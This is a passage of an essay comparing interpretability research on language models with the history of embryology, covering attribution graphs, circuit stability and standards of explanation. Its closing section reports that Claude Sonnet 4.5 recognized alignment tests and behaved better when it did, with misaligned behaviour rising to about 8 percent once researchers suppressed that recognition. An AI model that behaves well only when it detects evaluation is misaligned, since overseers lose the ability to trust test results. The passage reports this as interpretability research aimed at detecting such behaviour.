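One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, while "capital" and "state" activate features that make the model likely to name a capital. Both groups then contribute to features that raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also shows a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combines two steps of reasoning with something more like an association.

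The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia led to "Atlanta", and those for the Byzantine Empire to "Constantinople". These swaps pass the test for an instructive cause, because the answer changed to match the features the researchers put in.

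Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. For some of the unsuccessful prompts, too much of the calculation is in the error terms. For others, the interesting step is how an attention head comes to attend to a particular earlier token, which the method takes as given. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method to trace which features cause a head to attend where it does.

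Davidson's complaint about Meinhardt applies to transcoders too. Training rewards a transcoder for predicting the MLPs' outputs, so it may compute them differently than the MLPs do. The error terms can't show this, because they would be zero for a transcoder that gave perfect outputs by the wrong method. The swaps are better evidence, since the researchers made them in the original model.

### A small network that people solved

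Some very small networks can be explained completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, since seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. The network learned to use something like a set of clocks.

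It represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle 2π*ka*/113, for about five values of *k*. Using standard identities from trigonometry, it combines these into the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score close to a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but one clock isn't enough to pick that answer out reliably. With *k* = 1, the number next to the right answer scores 0.998. With *k* = 52, that number scores −0.97, but a number 50 places from the right answer scores 0.998. Adding the two clocks gives the right answer a score of 2 and each of those two wrong answers a score below 0.1.

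Nanda and colleagues found the expected waves in the weights and showed that the network still worked when they removed everything except the main frequencies. In the same year, Andrey Gromov wrote a formula for the weights of a related two-layer network that does modular arithmetic, and found that training produces similar weights. Gromov's work is reconstruction in the strict sense, because the network works with weights derived from the explanation rather than from training.

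But the explanation doesn't cover every network that learns the task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that modest changes to the architecture can lead a network to learn a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm. Flies and beetles likewise use many of the same genes to make segments in different ways.

Researchers have since looked for similar methods in language models. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) studied addition in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, which combines several clocks with a straight line for size, and argued that the models add by rotating this helix. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic in models of similar size as "a bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as answers within a certain range. In Haiku,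 Lindsey and colleagues found that for 36 + 59 one group of features estimates the size of the answer while another determines that it ends in 5. Researchers have found elements of the clock in larger models, but nobody has explained addition in one of them as completely as in the small transformer.

Simon and colleagues want theories of another kind, which would predict a few overall quantities for many networks. Simon and colleagues call this "learning mechanics" and expect it to be the physics of deep learning, with interpretability as its biology. They start from cases that people can solve exactly, such as networks without any nonlinear steps. In the simplest case, a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. If the weights start out equal, their product *p* approaches its target *s* according to

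d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(*s* − *p*)

Learning is slow while *p* is small, then speeds up and levels off. Doubling a small starting value of *p* makes the rise come earlier by about (ln 2)/(2*s*), much as doubling Bicoid should move a boundary by *L* ln 2. Fly embryos did not match that formula exactly, and the mismatch led biologists to the corrections made by other genes. A simple theory of training could be useful in the same way if researchers can measure real networks precisely enough to see where it fails.

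### Size, missing parts and untried interventions

The sea urchin program covers about 50 of the animal's roughly 23,000 genes, in four regions of the embryo over 30 hours. Martik and colleagues count at least 15 cell types by the start of gastrulation, so the program leaves out much of even the early embryo. In a 2012 statement from Caltech, Davidson said a complete model was just a matter of time, effort and resources. Haiku's transcoder is far larger, with 30 million features, but each graph uses only a tiny fraction of them and applies to one prompt.

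This difference matters more than the number of parts. The same 50 rules apply in every region at every hour and produce different results because the inputs differ. An attribution graph is closer to a record of which genes were affecting one another in one cell at one moment. Researchers could in principle draw a single diagram for all prompts from the fixed weights between features, but interference between features would make it hard to read.

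Researchers have had general descriptions of small networks for decades. In the 1990s, they extracted finite state automata from recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. A finite state automaton is a list of states with rules for moving between them. Barez and colleagues see this work as a forerunner of today's circuit research, but nobody has extracted anything so compact from a large language model. In *Brief Notes on the Meaning of a Genomic Control System for Animal Embryogenesis*, Davidson (2014) likewise called the behaviour of the sea urchin program "automaton-like".

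Interpretability researchers can measure what their models leave out more easily than Davidson's group could. They know the true output of every MLP, so they can calculate how much of it the features miss for each prompt. Davidson's group could find a missing connection only when the model predicted a gene's expression incorrectly. If two missing connections cancelled each other out, or affected a gene that nobody was measuring, the model would have looked complete. But an error term gives only the size and direction of what is missing, while a mismatch in one gene at one hour suggests a particular experiment.

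The fly decoder is the most convincing of the large-scale biological models in this section at predicting interventions that nobody has tried, because it had no parameters left to adjust when it was tested on the mutants. The swaps in Haiku also tested real predictions, and the model's answers were too specific to be explained by luck. However, the researchers chose which features to swap and how strongly, and they used prompts whose graphs they could already read. The figure of one quarter measures how often the researchers found a graph satisfying, not how often its predictions came true.

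Ameisen and colleagues checked this more systematically by changing features in both the replacement model and the original and comparing the effects. The two agreed reasonably well soon after the change, but errors built up in later layers. Researchers could go further by repeating Kühn and colleagues' test on attribution graphs. They would use every graph, including those that made no sense to them, to predict the effect of silencing each of its features, then compare the accuracy of these predictions with that of predictions from graphs with shuffled arrows. Testing each prediction in sea urchins would require injecting and examining a new batch of embryos, but a computer could test thousands in a language model without anyone having to choose the promising ones first.

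## How far embryos are understood today and what each advance waited for

In a 1994 essay in *Science*, Lewis Wolpert asked, "Will the egg be computable?" He meant whether anyone could predict the embryo from a complete description of the fertilized egg, including all its DNA and the location of every protein and RNA. *Counting with Cilia* traces a version of the question to Sydney Brenner. Wolpert was cautiously hopeful, and thought biologists could be excused for believing, perhaps wrongly, that they already knew the basic principles and would spend the next 20 years on details.

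The philosopher Alex Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, points out that embryos are computable in a trivial sense. An embryo is a physical machine, so some computable function describes what it does. Even a vitalist like Driesch could agree, as long as the function could include entelechy. For the claim to be interesting, the function must start from molecules alone, break down into simple steps, and explain a great variety of animals with fairly few genes and rules.

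Trained networks are computable in the trivial sense that anyone with a language model's weights can calculate its response to any prompt without understanding anything about the model. For embryos, Wolpert wanted a description of cells that was simpler than a full simulation and would account for development without following each cell in detail.

In 2009 Lewis Wolpert bet the biologist Rupert Sheldrake a case of port that, by May 2029, biologists would be able to predict every detail of at least one animal or plant from the genome of the fertilized egg. This is harder than the 1994 version, because a genome alone leaves out the molecules that the mother puts in the egg. According to a short essay on the website Edge, nobody can make such predictions yet, but someday it will be possible. Stanislav Shvartsman, who leads a group studying fly development at the Flatiron Institute in New York,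 has a more modest goal. In the Simons Foundation's *Computing the Egg* (2020), he hopes to predict how complex form begins, though maybe not the position of every hair follicle.

### Description and mechanism in three animals

Biologists have got furthest with description. They have had the worm's complete cell lineage since 1983, and in 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring of all 302 neurons in the adult hermaphrodite. In 2024 a large collaboration did the same for the roughly 139,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain. For the mouse, biologists have the atlas of 12.4 million nuclei but no lineage chart like the worm's, because mouse cells don't follow a fixed lineage. In 2018 Kate McDole and colleagues filmed living mouse embryos and tracked their cells for about two days, from gastrulation to the first organs.

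Some parts of an animal have no fixed layout. *Marr's Three Levels for Embryonic Development* (Brückner and Tkačik, 2026) points out that large blood vessels have names and are in the same places in everyone, while the finest branches follow only statistical rules. A complete map of one mouse's capillaries would therefore be wrong for another mouse.

Biologists' understanding of mechanisms is patchier. The fly's segments are among the best-explained parts of any embryo. In the worm, Hilary Ellis and Robert Horvitz found in 1986 that the cells that normally die on schedule survive if either of two genes is broken. In the mouse, biologists still can't explain how an embryo reaches the right size. In the early 1960s two researchers independently fused pairs of eight-cell mouse embryos, and the combined embryos developed into normal mice. Busby and colleagues describe how double-sized embryos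 return to normal size by skipping a burst of cell division that ordinary embryos go through a little over six days after mating. Nobody knows how the cells detect that their embryo is too big.

### From gene activity to shape

Deichmann judges that gene network models have been most successful at explaining cell fate, and that they neglect the mechanics of tissues. A gene network can specify which fly cells become mesoderm, but it doesn't explain why the sheet of cells folds inwards. The sheet bends because the future mesoderm cells tighten at their outer ends and become wedge-shaped. Mechanical forces also affect gene activity. In 2003 Emmanuel Farge gently squeezed fly embryos and found that *twist*, a gene normally active in the future mesoderm, switched on all the way around the embryo.

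Sometimes a simple physical law explains a movement that would be hard to explain from genes. While a fly egg is forming, neighbouring cells empty their contents into it. The biologist Jasmin Imran Alsous showed measurements of this to a mathematician, who recognized the two-balloon problem, in which the smaller of two connected balloons may empty into the larger. For a round drop with surface tension *γ* and radius *r*,

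extra pressure inside = 2*γ*/*r*

A drop with half the radius of another has twice the extra pressure, so its contents flow into the larger drop if the two are connected. The Simons Foundation reports that a model based on surface tension predicted what Imran Alsous had seen.

Combining the two kinds of explanation is harder. Brückner and Tkačik's general scheme for how embryos form patterns assumes a fixed number of cells in fixed positions. They say that including cells that divide, die and move is a major step still to come. Biasuz, Leggio and colleagues are more optimistic. In *The "computable egg"*, they review models that combine imaging, gene activity and physical measurements, and say these are starting to explain in physical terms how the genome controls each cell's behaviour.

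### Predictions that lose to an average

Predicting how cells in a dish will respond to a change in one gene should be easier than predicting how an embryo will develop, because the cells don't have to form a body. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models with deliberately simple rules. Five were foundation models, which are trained on the gene activity of huge numbers of cells before researchers adapt them to a task.

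One test used human leukaemia cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and of 124 pairs. The models learned from all the single changes and half of the pairs, then had to predict the other half. The simple rule just adds the separate effects of changing genes A and B:

predicted activity = (activity with A raised) + (activity with B raised) − (normal activity)

If another gene's activity is normally 5 on a logarithmic scale, 7 with A raised and 6 with B raised, the rule adds the two increases and predicts 8 with both raised. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this rule. The rule can't predict interactions, where changing two genes together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. But the models were no better at identifying interactions than the assumption that changing both genes has no effect.

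In another test, the models had to predict the effects of changing single genes that had not been changed in their training data. None consistently predicted better than the average of the training results. A linear model trained on similar experiments in a different cell line made the most accurate predictions, so data from cells with changed genes helped more than data from undisturbed cells.

Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, explains why earlier scores looked so good. Changing one gene usually affects at most a few hundred of the thousands that researchers measure, so a model that predicts an unchanged cell is nearly right. In one set of experiments, predictions from a model called GEARS had a correlation of 0.977 with measured gene activity. For the changes in activity, the correlation was only 0.076, while predicting the same average change every time gave 0.267. Gao retrained the model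 to predict changes and added a correction from similar experiments, which raised the correlation to about 0.22. This was still lower than predicting the average change, although the retrained model was better at predicting whether activity would go up or down.

Other results from 2026 show partial progress. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 data sets. PerturbNet was best at predicting which genes would respond to new changes, but no method worked reliably on new types of cell. In *VCBench* (2026), two methods correctly predicted the direction of change for about 81 percent of the genes that clearly responded, but predicted changes less than a third of their real size. A recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that foundation models do better on some newer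 measures and describes the question as open.

Many of these tests used cancer cells, so they provide little direct evidence about embryos. Still, their results contrast sharply with those of the fly decoder, which predicted the stripes of mutants from only four proteins. Its task was much narrower, and decades of genetics had already shown which four proteins to measure.

### Control without a full explanation

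Biologists can often produce a result that they couldn't have predicted in detail. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the gene *eyeless* in parts of fly larvae that don't normally form eyes, and the adults had eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. The mouse version of the gene also worked, but it produced fly eyes. The gene starts eye development, but most of the information about how to build the eye comes from the fly's own tissue.

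In 2006, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka turned mouse skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, which can become any cell type in the body. They first did this by adding 24 genes together, then cut the list to ten and finally to four by testing what happened when they left out one gene at a time. Fewer than one cell in a hundred responded, and they couldn't explain why the rest didn't.

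In 2011 Baris Tursun and colleagues turned worm cells that would normally have made eggs or sperm into neurons. They added a transcription factor for neurons, but also had to reduce a protein that prevents these cells from responding to it.

### Growing an embryo and building one

Stem cells can now form structures that look much like embryos, without an egg or sperm. In 2014 Susanne van den Brink and colleagues made small balls of mouse stem cells and briefly activated Wnt signalling in them. The balls grew longer and developed a front and back, but no brain. By 2020 researchers had grown versions with somites and a neural tube.

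In 2022 groups led by Jacob Hanna and Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz combined three kinds of mouse cell, two of them prepared to form the tissues that support an embryo. After about eight days, some of the mixtures resembled a mouse embryo 8.5 days into its roughly 20-day gestation, with a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain. But in Hanna's experiments only about 0.5 percent of the mixtures got that far.

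These experiments show which cells and conditions are enough to start development, and researchers can leave out an ingredient to see what fails. But the cells assembled themselves, using a genome and machinery that nobody had to understand. Growing an embryo this way is more like training another neural network than writing its weights from an explanation. *Minimal Developmental Computation* describes the same gap: biologists have found many mechanisms that are necessary for an animal's form, but know much less about which principles are sufficient to produce it.

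Building from understood parts has worked on a much smaller scale. In 2000 Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built a genetic toggle switch in bacteria. In 2018 Satoshi Toda and colleagues gave cultured mouse cells an artificial signalling system, in which contact with one kind of cell made another kind stickier. The mixed cells sorted themselves into layers, as planned. These layers are much simpler than a body, but the researchers knew the rules that produced them because they had designed those rules themselves.

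The counterpart in neural networks is a circuit whose weights researchers rewrite by hand. In 2021 Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied ten neurons in an image network, each of which responds to curves at a particular angle. The circuit that produces these responses has more than 50,000 weights, but the researchers could summarize it in a few sentences. Early neurons detect short edges, and later ones combine these into lines and small curves. A curve neuron receives positive weights from lines and curves that follow its arc and negative weights from those that run against it. The researchers then wrote new weights by hand from this description, and the resulting neurons responded to curves much as the originals did. This is strong evidence for the explanation, but it covers only a small part of one network. Researchers have rarely managed this outside such circuits and tiny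 networks like those for modular arithmetic.

### Standards that changed along the way

People who disagree about how well embryos are understood may want different things from an explanation. Keller's *Making Sense of Life* (2002) tells the history of developmental biology in three parts: models that did without genes; genetic metaphors such as the "program"; and computers, recombinant DNA and molecular imaging. *Biologists' lives full of worrying words*, a Times Higher Education review of the book (2003), mentions that around 1910 Stéphane Leduc mixed chemical solutions that grew into shapes like fungi. Some people thought this helped to explain life, but today almost nobody would accept resemblance alone as an explanation.

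Biologists have also differed over how abstract an explanation can be. According to *Turing pattern design principles and their robustness*, biologists took up Wolpert's idea of positional information immediately and enthusiastically, unlike Turing's model. Wolpert's 1969 paper cited much experimental work, while Turing's cited only six publications.

Creath and Maienschein's *Biology and Epistemology* (2000) summarizes a related chapter in which Keller argues that explanations serve the needs of particular experiments. Biologists who explain development through the actions of single genes find redundancy a nuisance, because they can remove a gene and see no effect. Those who want to explain why development is so reliable expect redundancy and would distrust an account without it. Self-repair in language models can be viewed in the same two ways. It makes ablation harder to interpret, but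 a good explanation may also need to cover it.

Keller also thinks that some natural phenomena may be too complex for people to understand. Reviewing the book in American Scientist (2002), the philosopher David Hull replied that scientists have to assume they can understand whatever they study, or they would have no reason to study it. He accepted that they may be mistaken and may have to settle for "good enough."

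### Missing tools and wrong questions

A rough way to separate the causes of delay is to compare the date of each advance with the date its most important tool became available, though choosing that tool involves some judgement. A short gap suggests that biologists had been waiting for the tool, and a long one suggests that something else was missing.

| Advance | Important tool | Approximate gap |
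|---|---|---|
| Cell theory, 1838–39 | Microscopes with colour-corrected lenses, about 1830 | 10 years |
| Organizer grafts, 1921 | Combining embryos of two species with different pigments, 1903 | 20 years |
| Heidelberg fly screen, 1978 | Causing mutations with X-rays, 1927 | 50 years |
| Complete worm lineage, 1983 | Optics for seeing unstained living cells, 1950s | 30 years |
| Removing chosen genes from mice, 1989 | Growing mouse embryonic stem cells in culture, 1981 | 10 years |
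| Noggin, the organizer protein, 1992 | Gene cloning, 1973 | 20 years |
| Cell atlases of whole embryos, 2018 | Sequencing the RNA of a single cell, 2009 | 10 years |

Fly geneticists waited longest, although they could break genes for most of that time. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard explain that these geneticists mainly studied adult flies, and that the eggs were too opaque to examine easily. The Heidelberg team succeeded after biologists began examining the skins of larvae. Better chemical mutagens and breeding methods also helped, so looking at the wrong stage doesn't entirely explain the delay. Genetics and embryology had also separated in the 1920s and 1930s, and for decades most researchers in the two fields worked on different problems. Morgan, who had repeated Roux's experiment on frogs, became famous for his research on heredity in flies.

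Tracing the worm's cell lineage had to wait mostly for someone to choose the worm as a subject. The microscopes already existed when Brenner proposed studying it in 1963, but seeing living cells clearly was of limited use in an animal with millions of them.

Inadequate tools and the wrong question both delayed the discovery of the organizer's signal, and their effects are hard to separate. Biologists were looking for a signal that tells tissue to become nerve, when the organizer's proteins actually block a signal that tells it to become skin. But those proteins would have been just as scarce in the 1930s if biologists had been looking for a blocker. Gene cloning later avoided the scarcity by letting researchers make many copies of a gene's messenger RNA without purifying its protein. Gilbert describes how William Smith and Richard Harland found noggin this way. They injected RNA from whole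 groups of genes into frog embryos that lacked an organizer, kept the groups that restored the body axis, and split them repeatedly until one gene remained. If each split halves the group, ten splits are enough to find one gene among about 1,000.

Cloning also helped researchers correct the question they were asking. Ali Hemmati-Brivanlou and Douglas Melton put a defective receptor into frog embryos to test whether the protein activin induces mesoderm. Unexpectedly, the ectoderm began to make nerve proteins, which led them to the default model.

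Genome sequencing and gene editing have since removed another limit on research. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard write that biologists once depended on a few species with large collections of mutants, but can now do genetic research on a much wider range of animals.

### Which delays networks can avoid

Interpretability researchers start with equivalents of most of the tools that the table shows embryologists had to wait for. With access to a model's weights, they can record every activation, silence any part and repeat a run exactly. They can also train a small model for a particular question, which is easier than finding a suitable animal, such as a worm, to study. These advantages are smaller for outsiders, who usually can't see the weights of the leading commercial models, and for experiments that require retraining a large model.

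But the fly geneticists waited so long partly because they needed a better way to see what each mutation did. Researchers who score every ablation of a neural network by a single number may also need a better measure, and more computing power won't provide it.

Choosing a unit of analysis has also caused delays that better access couldn't prevent. Researchers could fully observe the neurons throughout their dispute over whether to replace them with autoencoder features. They disagreed about what to infer from the neurons and which tests a good unit should pass.

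Researchers also haven't settled what an explanation of a network should achieve. Some would accept a graph for one prompt, while others want a formula for the loss, or weights that someone can write by hand. The tests on cells suggest a minimum standard that all of them could adopt. An explanation should predict the effect of an untried change better than the average effect of past changes does, and the effect of two changes together better than the sum of their separate effects does.

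## The argument from embryos to trained networks, premise by premise

John Wentworth's *Book Review* begins with a talk by a synthetic biologist who had used a genetic algorithm to evolve an electronic circuit. The algorithm repeatedly varies circuits at random and keeps the ones that work best. The biologist took the resulting circuit to an electrical engineer, who refused to analyse it "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". The biologist thought the same was true of organisms, so people could take them apart and simulate them but had no reason to expect any deeper understanding.

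Wentworth used to agree, and held the same view of neural networks, until Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits changed his mind. His review is the best short statement of the case for optimism. With the history of embryology added, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Embryos are grown, not designed.
2. Biologists have still explained a lot about how they work.
3. They could do so because embryos consist of modules, reuse the same parts, work despite disturbances, and develop in much the same way each time.
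4. Trained networks have these properties too.
5. So people can come to understand trained networks.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second premise is true of some parts of some embryos, such as the fly's segments, but much less true of how a mouse embryo reaches the right size.

### Why robustness might force simplicity

Besides the motif counts, Wentworth has an argument about robustness that goes deeper. Cells are noisy, and the number of any molecule in them varies by chance. Suppose that a cell's receptors switch on a signalling molecule inside the cell, and something else switches it off at a fixed rate. The molecule settles where

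active ÷ inactive = (number of receptors × activation rate) ÷ (switching-off rate)

The activation rate depends on the signal outside. A cell that happens to have 20 percent more receptors will therefore react as if the signal were 20 percent stronger. Some real receptors avoid this by doing both jobs, so that

active ÷ inactive = (number of receptors × activation rate) ÷ (number of receptors × deactivation rate)

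The number of receptors cancels out. If the two rates are 3 and 1, three quarters of the molecules end up active whether the cell has 1,000 receptors or 1,200. Someone who didn't know about the noise might think it wasteful for a receptor to both activate and deactivate molecules.

Wentworth describes a similar result in embryo patterning. One group used a computer to search many possible settings of a patterning system for ones that produced a reliable pattern. The settings that worked fell into a few small regions, and all of them used much the same mechanism. He concludes that the need for robustness limits evolution to a handful of designs, and that people can understand them.

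His examples support the first half of that conclusion well. The second half doesn't follow from the first, because a problem could have a single robust solution that nobody can understand. The second half depends instead on how typical his examples are.

### Were the solved cases just the easy ones?

A commenter on the review pointed out that a textbook can include only the mechanisms that biologists have worked out. Suppose that half of all mechanisms are easy to understand and half are hard, and that biologists have solved 90 percent of the easy ones and 5 percent of the hard ones. About 95 percent of the solved mechanisms are then easy, and a reader of the textbook could not tell how many hard ones there are. The commenter's example of a possibly hard case was what happened in John von Neumann's brain when he founded a new branch of mathematics. This example is closer to what people want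 to explain in a large language model than a bacterium's response to sugar is.

Another commenter thought the same selection happens within each example. Feedback loops and complicated connections are harder to detect, so a published wiring diagram probably looks simpler than the real network.

Wentworth replied that every unfinished science has systems it hasn't explained yet, and that this doesn't make them opaque. He thought the main evidence that a system is opaque is that people have tried and failed to understand it. But this evidence can mislead. Biologists tried for about fifty years to identify the organizer's signal, and by the 1970s it would have looked opaque by Wentworth's test.

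A better response is to choose the sample before knowing which cases are easy. The Heidelberg screen came close to doing this. The team kept every mutant with a specific defect in the larva's skin, and all 13 of the gap and pair-rule genes turned out to make transcription factors that fit into one hierarchy. However, the team chose the skin because its defects were easy to see, just as Brenner chose the worm because it had few cells. The biologists' record is therefore good evidence that some grown systems are intelligible, but poor evidence of what share are.

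The third premise also overstates how much robustness helped. Robustness may limit the number of possible designs, but it also hides what each part does. Some zebrafish mutants, for example, had nothing visibly wrong with them.

### What a fly teaches about mice

Reuse helped biologists most when it extended across species. In 1984 researchers found that several Hox genes in flies, which control which structures form in each segment, share a stretch of DNA that frogs, mice and humans also have. In both flies and mice, Hox genes are arranged along the chromosome in the same order in which they act from head to tail. In 1990 Jarema Malicki and colleagues activated a mouse Hox gene throughout developing flies, and the flies' antennae began to turn into legs.

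Flies and frogs also share signals. In 1995 Scott Holley and colleagues showed that the fly gene *short gastrulation* does the same job as chordin, one of the organizer proteins that block BMP. The fly gene's messenger RNA affected the back-to-belly pattern of frog embryos, and chordin's messenger RNA worked in flies. The fly uses the gene on its belly side, where its nerve cord lies. Someone who had studied only flies could therefore have made a good guess about frogs.

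Such guesses can be wrong about important details. Pregnant mice and rats, for example, mostly tolerated thalidomide, partly because the proteins it acts on differ slightly between species.

Flies and mice share these genes because they inherited them from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago. Two networks trained from different random weights have no such ancestor. If both develop the same circuit, similar data, architectures and losses must have led them to it, much as marsupials in Australia and placental mammals elsewhere separately evolved into moles. An inherited part can persist even when another would work just as well, but convergence is likely only when a problem has few good solutions. We should therefore expect circuits to recur more reliably for simple tasks than for complicated ones.

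Some networks do share ancestry. Developers often make several assistants by further training one base model, and a circuit found in one may be in the others simply because they started with the same weights.

### The same steps, different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the one about who received a drink from John. In the 160-million-parameter model, one attention head began copying the right name about 4 billion tokens into training, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, a head that helped continue sequences such as the days of the week lost that role as another head took over. The model's performance hardly changed.

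To find out whether the method had changed, the researchers worked out the steps by which the finished model picks the right name. At each checkpoint they measured how much each step relied on the expected kind of head:

share = (effect of disabling the expected heads) ÷ (effect of disabling everything that could feed into that step)

If disabling the expected heads lowers the score by 3 and disabling everything lowers it by 4, the share is 75 percent. The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that make the final choice. They stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, in both small and larger models. The steps were therefore more stable than the heads that carried them out. But all the models came from one family and trained on the same data, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied methods.

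The evidence is less clear-cut when the random seed changes. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 26 designs, with 50 copies of most designs and five copies of the largest. They gave each copy the same prompts and recorded every head's attention pattern. For each head in one copy, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy, then averaged the similarity scores to get the head's stability. If a head's best matches in three other copies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its stability is 0.7.

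In one eight-layer model, average head stability was close to 1 in the first layer but fell to about 0.7 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. In the later layers, unstable heads also tended to matter more to the model than neighbouring heads. This makes it harder to apply findings about individual heads in one network to another. The residual stream was much more consistent. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in their four small models, which had the same overall organization but used different heads for the same functions.

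The scores probably overstate how similar the heads are, since each head's score comes from its best match, and two heads could attend to the same tokens but do different things with them.

### Many circuits for one computation

Circuits can differ even when the network stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the circuit-finding program ACDC on five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied whether the tokens were common or rare and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, as if the model had a separate mechanism for each.

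The researchers then tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, and the supposedly specialized connections helped there too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

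They compare this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures can do the same job. ACDC seems to pick one adequate set of connections out of many, and small differences in the input affect which one it picks. Researchers who find different circuits in two models therefore can't conclude that the models work differently. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for whatever stays the same across such changes and explaining the model at that level. For copying, that would be the algorithm rather than the list of connections.

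### Parts that serve every task

Modularity is where networks fit the argument least well. If a network has a module for addition, removing it should hurt addition more than it hurts anything else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks in five models. For each task they found the parts that mattered most on each of 1,000 examples, and kept those that recurred in at least half of them. They then calculated

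specificity gap = (accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by removing the other tasks' circuits)

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 40 points and removing one of the other circuits lowers it by 38 on average, the gap is 2 points. When the circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLPs, the average gap was 0.7 points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs.

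Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but they weren't consistent. With the first method, the neurons that recurred across a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of the circuit for any one example, compared with 89 percent for the larger parts. The two methods' circuits for the same task also overlapped less than one method's circuits for two different tasks.

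Embryology suggests a partial reply. Mice without the gene *Sonic hedgehog* have severe defects in the brain, spine and limbs, so by this test the gene isn't specific to anything. Biologists could still explain what it does in each place, because a gene's control DNA determines when and where cells use the gene, and often divides into pieces that work separately, like the seven modules beside *endo16*. Researchers might find something similar in a network's connections or learned features, but nobody has shown this yet. Li and Subramani report early evidence that circuits of learned features also fail to be both consistent and specific.

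Whether a system becomes modular may depend on what it has to do. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits by computer, as the biologist in Wentworth's story did. When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits usually became tangled. When the goal kept switching between two problems that shared subproblems, the circuits developed a separate module for each subproblem. Text contains many tasks that share subproblems, which might encourage modules in language models, but a result from circuits with a few logic gates may not hold for models with billions of weights.

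The need for robustness varies too. In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two tones apart. Some of its cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit stopped working properly when Thompson held them fixed. It depended on physical quirks of that chip and worked less well on others. A trained network is under less pressure than a living cell to avoid depending on such quirks, since a computer does the arithmetic almost identically every time. But developers can add some pressure. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads became much more consistent between copies when training included weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large. The fourth premise may therefore be truer of some networks than others, depending on how people train them.

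### From explanation to assurance

Even if people can understand trained networks the way they understand fly segments, how soon they can do it and how much they would miss also matter for safety.

Fly embryos haven't changed noticeably since 1980, so the Heidelberg results still apply to them. Language models are replaced much faster. By the time Anthropic published its attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, about five months after announcing the model, it had already released a more capable one. Findings that hold only for one set of weights can be out of date before anyone uses them, so it matters a lot whether the same circuits recur in other models.

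Coverage is a harder problem. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* test conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

A behavior that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, yet a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day would produce it about a hundred times daily. Researchers hope to find the mechanism responsible without waiting for it to act, but they can only do this if their explanation of the network covers that mechanism. Embryologists rarely needed explanations this complete. Spemann and Mangold described six embryos, which were enough to show that one tissue can change the fate of another.

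Theories of average behaviour don't solve the problem. Simon and colleagues expect theories of deep learning to predict typical behaviour accurately, not to set strict limits on the worst case. Biderman and colleagues point out that when researchers compare models trained from several seeds, they implicitly treat anything peculiar to one seed as noise. That is reasonable for a science of training, but people use one particular model, and its peculiarities may harm them.

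Unlike an embryo, a language model can also behave differently because someone is testing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model had also become much better at recognizing tests, and behaved well when it did. When Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

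The biologists' methods offer no precedent for this problem, but a fairly simple intervention partly solved it. The 8 percent figure is still hard to interpret, because steering can push a model into states it doesn't normally enter. The figure may therefore differ from what it would be if the model had simply not noticed the test.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott against mechanisms

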